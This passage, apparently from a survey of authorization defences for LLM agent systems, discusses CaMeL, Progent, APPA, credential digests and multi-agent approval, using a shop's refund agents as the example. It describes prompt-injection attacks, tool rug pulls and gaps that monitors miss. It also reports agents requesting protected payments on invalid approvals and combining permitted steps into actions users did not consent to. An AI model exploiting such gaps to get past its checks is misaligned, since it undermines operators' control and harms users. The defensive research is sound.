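Suppose the supplier's email contains a hidden instruction to refund $900 to a different card. The second model may follow the instruction, but it can only return a value and cannot add a step. The card number still comes from the order records. If the model returns $900 as the amount, the engine refuses the refund because the order cost $60. If the model returns $60 instead of $30, however, the refund goes through. The email's author can no longer choose the action but can still supply a false value for it, within the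 limits the rules set.

The check does not need a message graph because it depends on the action and the origin of its values. If the intake agent starts a subagent, G-Safeguard needs a new node, but the rule about refunds stays the same. However, every action that matters has to pass through the engine, including anything an agent can do from a shell. Each value's origin also has to stay recorded as the value moves through the system. CaMeL can follow every value because its software runs the whole program, but in the shop, the amount might pass through the task board or the supervisor's notes before it reaches the refunds agent. If the board does not store origins, the engine has to treat everything read from it as untrusted.

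### What the plan fixes in advance

CaMeL fixes the steps, the tools and the rules before either model reads anything untrusted. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, object that this requires changes to the agent's internal design and affects how useful the agent is. An example from the same paper suggests why. A user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice, and the email asks the agent to summarize the user's recent mail and post the summary to the user's Slack account. A program written before anyone opens the email can contain only the step that fetches it. The designer can have the agent stop there or let it write a second program from the email's contents, but then whoever wrote the email helps choose the actions.

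In open-ended work, an agent may discover which resource or tool it needs only after it has seen some results. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), lists this first among the difficulties of controlling agents.

Tracking origins creates another problem for long tasks. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, give an agent's context a label (R, t), where R is the set of people who may receive its contents and t is its level of trust. When the agent reads something new, the labels combine as

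(R, t) ∧ (R′, t′) = (R ∩ R′, min(t, t′)).

Suppose the shop's supervisor starts with trusted material that the manager, the accountant and the customer may all see. It then reads a price list meant only for the manager and the accountant, which removes the customer from R. Next it reads a customer's complaint, which lowers t. Reading more can never restore either part of the label, so by mid-morning the supervisor may be unable to do its job, because the rules correctly stop it from emailing customers or approving refunds.

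### Policies that change during a task

Progent lets the policy change as the agent learns more. A policy is a list of rules that allow or forbid each tool depending on its arguments, and anything without a matching rule is forbidden. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and may propose a new one after each tool call. An SMT solver, a program that checks logical formulas, then compares the two. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, the new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

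A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

Any other change needs approval from a person or from an approval rule that the operator has set.

In the example, the first policy allows only a search for Alice's email. After reading it, the model proposes permission to read recent mail, look up the user's Slack name and post to Slack, which needs approval because it is an expansion. When the lookup returns "alice", the model limits posts to that recipient, and the change takes effect at once. One of the recent emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. Even if this instruction leads the model to propose permission to send email, the solver classes the proposal as an expansion and the approver can refuse it. Replacing "alice" with "bob" would also need approval, because it allows a call that the old policy did not.

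Progent lowered the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% for GPT-4o agents, which completed about as many tasks as before. On ASB, another test of prompt injection, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi, He and colleagues obtained these figures with an approver that accepted every expansion, to represent a careless user. When they kept the first policy fixed, the rate on AgentDojo was 2.5%. About 96% of the reduction therefore came from a policy that the model wrote before reading anything untrusted, which supports CaMeL's basic idea. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded.

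Only 6% of the updates were expansions, so the reviewer saw few of the repeated approval requests that seemed to make Anthropic's testers less careful. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent's model-written updates for relying on careful prompting and recommends a separate model to judge them. The solver partly addresses this criticism by preventing a manipulated update from taking effect silently, but an approver may still accept the update.

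Shi, He and colleagues also tested a team with a coordinator and six specialised agents. They applied one policy to all calls from the team to its tools, with no rules about messages between the agents, and stopped more than 95% of the attacks that had succeeded without Progent. However, Progent cannot stop an attack that uses only permitted actions, such as one that steers an agent towards the attacker's product among several valid choices. Because it checks the arguments the agent sends, it would also have missed the hidden recipient that postmark-mcp added afterwards.

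DRIFT, another system of this kind, plans a sequence of function calls and sets limits on their parameters. According to Zhou and Zhang, it can revise both the sequence and the limits during the task, based on what the agent has found so far. Shi, He and colleagues point out that a language model generates the policy, with no deterministic check afterwards. A persuasive email might therefore expand what the agent is allowed to do without anyone's approval.

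In APPA the rules stay fixed and the software grants exceptions. If a check fails, the software searches for a permitted way to continue. For example, it can ask an authority that the operator registered in advance for a ruling. The authority can be a person, a set of written rules or a second language model. It sees the exact call and can approve only that call, and its ruling does not change the agent's label. If the authority is a language model, an attacker can try to persuade it, but it can never approve more than the operator has allowed.

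APPA can also send a temporary child agent to read the untrusted material. In the shop, the child could read a complaint and return one word from a fixed list, such as "lost", "damaged" or "late". The supervisor never receives the customer's text, so the supervisor's label doesn't change. A hidden instruction could still make the child return "lost" for a parcel that arrived, so the operator has to decide whether to trust the answer. An attacker can do much more with subagents that report in free text, like those in OpenClaw.

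Before allowing a call, APPA also works out the label that the call would produce. For example, one test tool reads a confidential ledger and emails it to an outsider in a single call. A monitor that checked only the agent's current label would allow the call and detect the leak after the email had been sent. In 1,320 test runs with APPA on, Kravchenko and colleagues observed no successful attacks, and the agents completed between 64.2% and 91% of their tasks. The lower figure suggests that agents often fail to recover from a refusal.

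Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, propose that an agent earn authority under a fixed ceiling. The user sets the ceiling B when granting the permission, and at each moment the agent's active authority is

P(t) = P_proposed(t) ∩ B.

The active part can shrink at any time but can grow only on evidence that the grant specifies. Only the user can raise B. For example, the shop's refunds agent might start with a limit of $20, move to $50 after a month without errors, and never go above $100. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar structure, in which authority rises and falls with the currently valid evidence.

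Test results and a good record are weak evidence of security against an attacker, because the agent usually produces them. Zhang and Zhang conclude that when the agent controls the evidence, the security guarantee remains B. The shop's manager should therefore choose the $100 ceiling as if the agent had that authority from the first day. Lowering the guarantee below B requires evidence the agent cannot create, such as an outside audit or a new signature from a person.

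The grant also lists the kinds of change after which it remains valid. For example, it might allow new notes but not a new model. After a change outside the list, the software suspends the grant even if the next action is well under the ceiling. The list can include a change of phase, as when a coding agent stops testing and starts publishing. Such a change could make the consequences of the next action much more serious even if A, C, T, M and P all stay the same.

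Zhang and Zhang prove that no change to the agent can take its effects beyond the ceiling, provided that, among other things, each action does no more than the monitor believes it will:

Eff(S, a) ⊆ Req(a).

Here Req(a) is the set of effects the monitor has verified for action a, and Eff(S, a) is what actually happens. A tool like postmark-mcp breaks this condition. The paper reports no measurements, so we don't know how often such a system would suspend agents after harmless changes.

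### Steps that pass one at a time

Checking actions one at a time can allow a sequence that breaks a rule. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, give the example of an agent that reads a sensitive file and then sends an email, when neither action is forbidden by itself. If the shop allows refunds of up to $50 without approval, ten refunds of $45 to one customer all pass, for a total of $450. The engine can catch both cases if it records earlier actions and has a rule about the sequence or the total.

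*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a kind of violation that a record of one run cannot reveal. A user asks an assistant to arrange a team meeting and lets it share when the user is free or busy. The assistant can also see why the user is busy, but those reasons must not affect what it tells others. The example compares two possible versions of the same week.

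| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Free slots | Tuesday 10 a.m., Thursday 2 p.m. | Tuesday 10 a.m., Thursday 2 p.m. |
| Reason for being busy on Wednesday | Ordinary meeting | Confidential interview |
| Slot the assistant offers | Tuesday 10 a.m. | Thursday 2 p.m. |

Reading the calendar, choosing a free slot and sending it are all permitted in both versions. But if the reason for Wednesday's appointment changed the offer, the assistant has let confidential information influence what it discloses, and someone who knows its habits could learn from the reply. For two runs with the same request, the rule is

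D(x) = D(x′) ⇒ α(y) = α(y′),

where x and x′ are the two calendars, D keeps only the free and busy times, y and y′ are the replies, and α keeps the parts of a reply that matter, such as the slot.

A single run compared with itself always satisfies this rule, so a monitor that sees one run at a time and never raises a false alarm can never detect a violation, however capable the model behind it. A monitor that allows false alarms can catch violations. For example, it could block every reply after the assistant has seen the reasons, but the assistant would then be useless for scheduling.

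In the researchers' tests, nine language models almost always approved the individual actions of such a violation but flagged it when they saw both runs. None of the six existing guardrails they examined compares runs. Comparison is harder with real agents because their answers vary at random. One pair of different offers proves little, so an auditor would need many runs with each calendar.

An operator can often avoid the problem by withholding sensitive information from the agent. If the calendar tool returns only free and busy times, the reasons for the busy times cannot influence the offer. This works less well for agents that need the sensitive details for another part of their job, although the operator could split that job between two agents.

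Ordinary sequences of actions also caused failures in practice. In 22 of 60 runs, a live agent on an open-weights model combined permitted steps into something the user had not consented to. A guard that checked each action against the user's intent made no measurable difference, but one that checked the combination eliminated the failures. In a separate audit, Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every type of violation. Pandey and colleagues observe that this agent was safe because of how the model behaved, and that no monitor had caught anything.

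### Who sends, who approves and who executes

The authority to approve a refund and the ability to make one are separate from the message routes in the shop's declared graph. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes a system with three structures. The first records which agents can exchange messages, the second which combinations of people or services can approve each action, and the third which agents can request the action and whether the tool checks for approval before acting.

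Their example is a $100 expense claim that nobody has really approved. An agent that passes on a message about the approval needs no power to sign it. If payment requires signatures from two of three designated parties, an attacker who controls one of them cannot produce a valid proof. The smallest number of signers the attacker must control is

κ(x) = min |Q|, over all groups Q that can approve action x,

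which is one for a single signer and two for the two-of-three rule.

The researchers tested the three structures separately. When the final message stayed the same, the route it had taken made little difference. Across four models and 12,480 calls, none of 27 comparisons showed a large effect, which they defined as a statistically significant difference of at least 10 percentage points. When agents along the way could rewrite the message, the results depended on the model. In one set-up, switching from one route to another lowered the rate of wrongful payments and similar actions by 33 points with GPT-5.4 and 17 with Claude Sonnet 5, but raised it by 7 with Llama 4 Maverick. The route a message takes may therefore be a weaker guide to the danger than what agents do to the message along the way.

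In another test, Nemotron 3 Super and Llama requested the protected action in 52.1% and 54.2% of trials even though the approval was invalid. The tool carried out none of these requests because it is designed to refuse every invalid proof. The request rates are more informative because they show how much harm the same models could do with an unguarded tool. Counting both requests and completed actions shows that the models were easily misled but the system still blocked the protected action.

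A valid proof can still support a false claim. When an attacker controlled enough signers, the tool had to accept the proof. Signs of authority also influenced the models without helping them tell true claims from false ones. In one test, authenticated delegation made Claude 33 to 42 points more likely to choose the protected action when the claim was false, with a similar increase when it was true.

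The separation is useful in a dynamic agent system because the three structures can change separately. When an agent joins the shop's team, it adds message routes, but it can't approve refunds unless someone gives it a signing key. The operator can therefore let message routes change freely while keeping strict control of the other two structures. Shared credentials undo this separation, because a subagent that inherits its supervisor's login can sign as the supervisor. OpenClaw's subagents can inherit logins in this way. Requiring two signers also gives less protection than it appears to if both rely on the same information. Doug and Mira, for example, each treated the other's agreement as evidence.

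### Tying a credential to the agent's configuration

All these checks assume that the agent using a credential is still the one that received it. Several proposals try to verify this with a hash of the agent's configuration. IETF's *Agentic JWT Protocol* (2025), an Internet-Draft and not yet a standard, identifies an agent by a hash of its system prompt, tools and model settings. If the agent's tools changed, its hash would change too, and a service could refuse its old credential.

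*Agents of Chaos* counted the file edits of three agents. If the digest had included memory, those agents would together have lost access about 32 times a day. Correcting a spelling changes a digest as much as adding an instruction to ignore the owner. Zhang and Zhang likewise object that exact matching, though it detects every change, rejects many harmless ones.

*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) avoids the difficulty by not checking memory. Its certificates depend on a digest of the agent's tools, so any change to the tools ends access, but notes and preferences can change freely. This would detect the voucher tool but not the reseller's note. For closed-source tools, the digest covers only the public description, so a change to the underlying code would also go undetected.

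Another option is to check the agent again after every change. *Governable Individuals* (2026) points out that this keeps the evidence current but gives up a lasting identity, because nothing establishes that the new version is a legitimate successor to the old one. The system in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) makes repeated checks faster by measuring only new components, but this does not help decide which changes are acceptable.

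*ElephantAgent* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes memory in its checks and allows it to change. After each authorised change, it records a digest of the agent's instructions, tools and memory in a log on separate protected machines. Before every cycle of planning and action, it recomputes the digest and stops the agent unless the result matches the latest log entry. The system protects what the agent reads and does not issue credentials, but a service could in principle require the same match before accepting a credential.

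The researchers tested two attacks, ten times each. One was a rug pull on a tool's description. In the other, the attacker restored an old copy of the project's instructions, from before the owner barred an outside reviewer from confidential code. The table shows how many trials ended with secret material reaching the attacker.

| Defence | Changed tool | Restored old instructions |
|---|---|---|
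| DeepSeek Harness, no added defence | 5 | 10 |
| Digests of approved tools | 0 | 10 |
| Signed memory entries | 10 | 10 |
| ElephantAgent | 0 | 0 |

The old instructions were genuine and contained nothing malicious, so a content filter would not flag them. Storing a signature or digest beside the file does not help either, because the attacker can restore the old one along with the old file. ElephantAgent detected the change because its log was stored elsewhere. It made coding tasks 2% to 7% slower, excluding variation in the model's response time.

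A matching digest shows that the memory changed only through the agent's normal operation, not that its contents are true. Jin and colleagues hid an instruction in a package notice that the agent read as part of its work, and the instruction entered the agent's memory. They used the log to restore the last clean version in every trial, but someone first has to notice the problem and decide which version was clean. The reseller's note would also pass, because the supervisor wrote it.

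The simulation in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) compares an agent's model, tools and prompt with the approved versions only once, when a request first enters the system. If a tool changes after that, the request continues under the old result, which is another time-of-check to time-of-use gap.

### Official guidance and current use

Zhou and Zhang argue that the permissions an agent needs depend on the plan it chooses. For example, an agent preparing a report needs permission to disclose the records if it uses an outside service, but not if it uses the company's own machines. They also argue that information found during a task can inform a decision but should not grant authority, that a restriction must keep its meaning when work passes to another agent or tool, and that software must reassess authorisation as the work changes. They recommend that tests examine both what the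 agent did and which unauthorised actions remained possible. By that standard, Claude Sonnet 4.6's good behaviour would not be enough to call a system secure.

The Gradient Institute published *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* in August 2026 with funding from the Australian government. The report distinguishes systems that one organisation governs, environments that several organisations share under agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. It advises organisations to work out who governs the agents their own will interact with, choose controls to match, and recognise where their control ends. It makes no policy recommendations.

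These distinctions affect which actions the shop can check. It can put a policy engine in front of all its own tools. If it joins a marketplace with its suppliers, it can still check what its own agents do there, but it depends on the suppliers to check theirs. On the open internet, it may not know who runs the other agents, so it can rely only on the limits it places on its own.

Simple versions of these checks are already in use. Surapani and colleagues report that Amazon's cloud service can restrict which groups of actions an agent may take, Google's can give each tool separate credentials, and Microsoft's can limit an agent by role. These controls establish that an agent may call a service, but not which user's task justifies the call, whose authority the agent is using or whether the call is safe given what the agent has just read. The review found few documented deployments that reliably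 trace each action to a person, keep it within what that person delegated and let the person contest it afterwards.

Finer controls exist mainly as research software. Sharma and Grossman (2026) complain in *AC4A* that current agents often get either full access to a service or none. Their system lets a user permit an agent to create calendar events but not delete them, and the agent cannot change that permission. They demonstrated it in two case studies. Shi, He and colleagues connected Progent to LangChain and OpenAI's Agents SDK with only a few lines of code, so adding such a check to an existing agent may not be the main obstacle, and writing good rules could take much longer.

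Surapani and colleagues suggest stricter checks for riskier actions. Under their scheme, the shop's agents could look up orders with a narrow credential, and each lookup would be logged. The payment service would check each ordinary refund against the order, and a person would approve anything large or hard to reverse, such as a payment to a new supplier.
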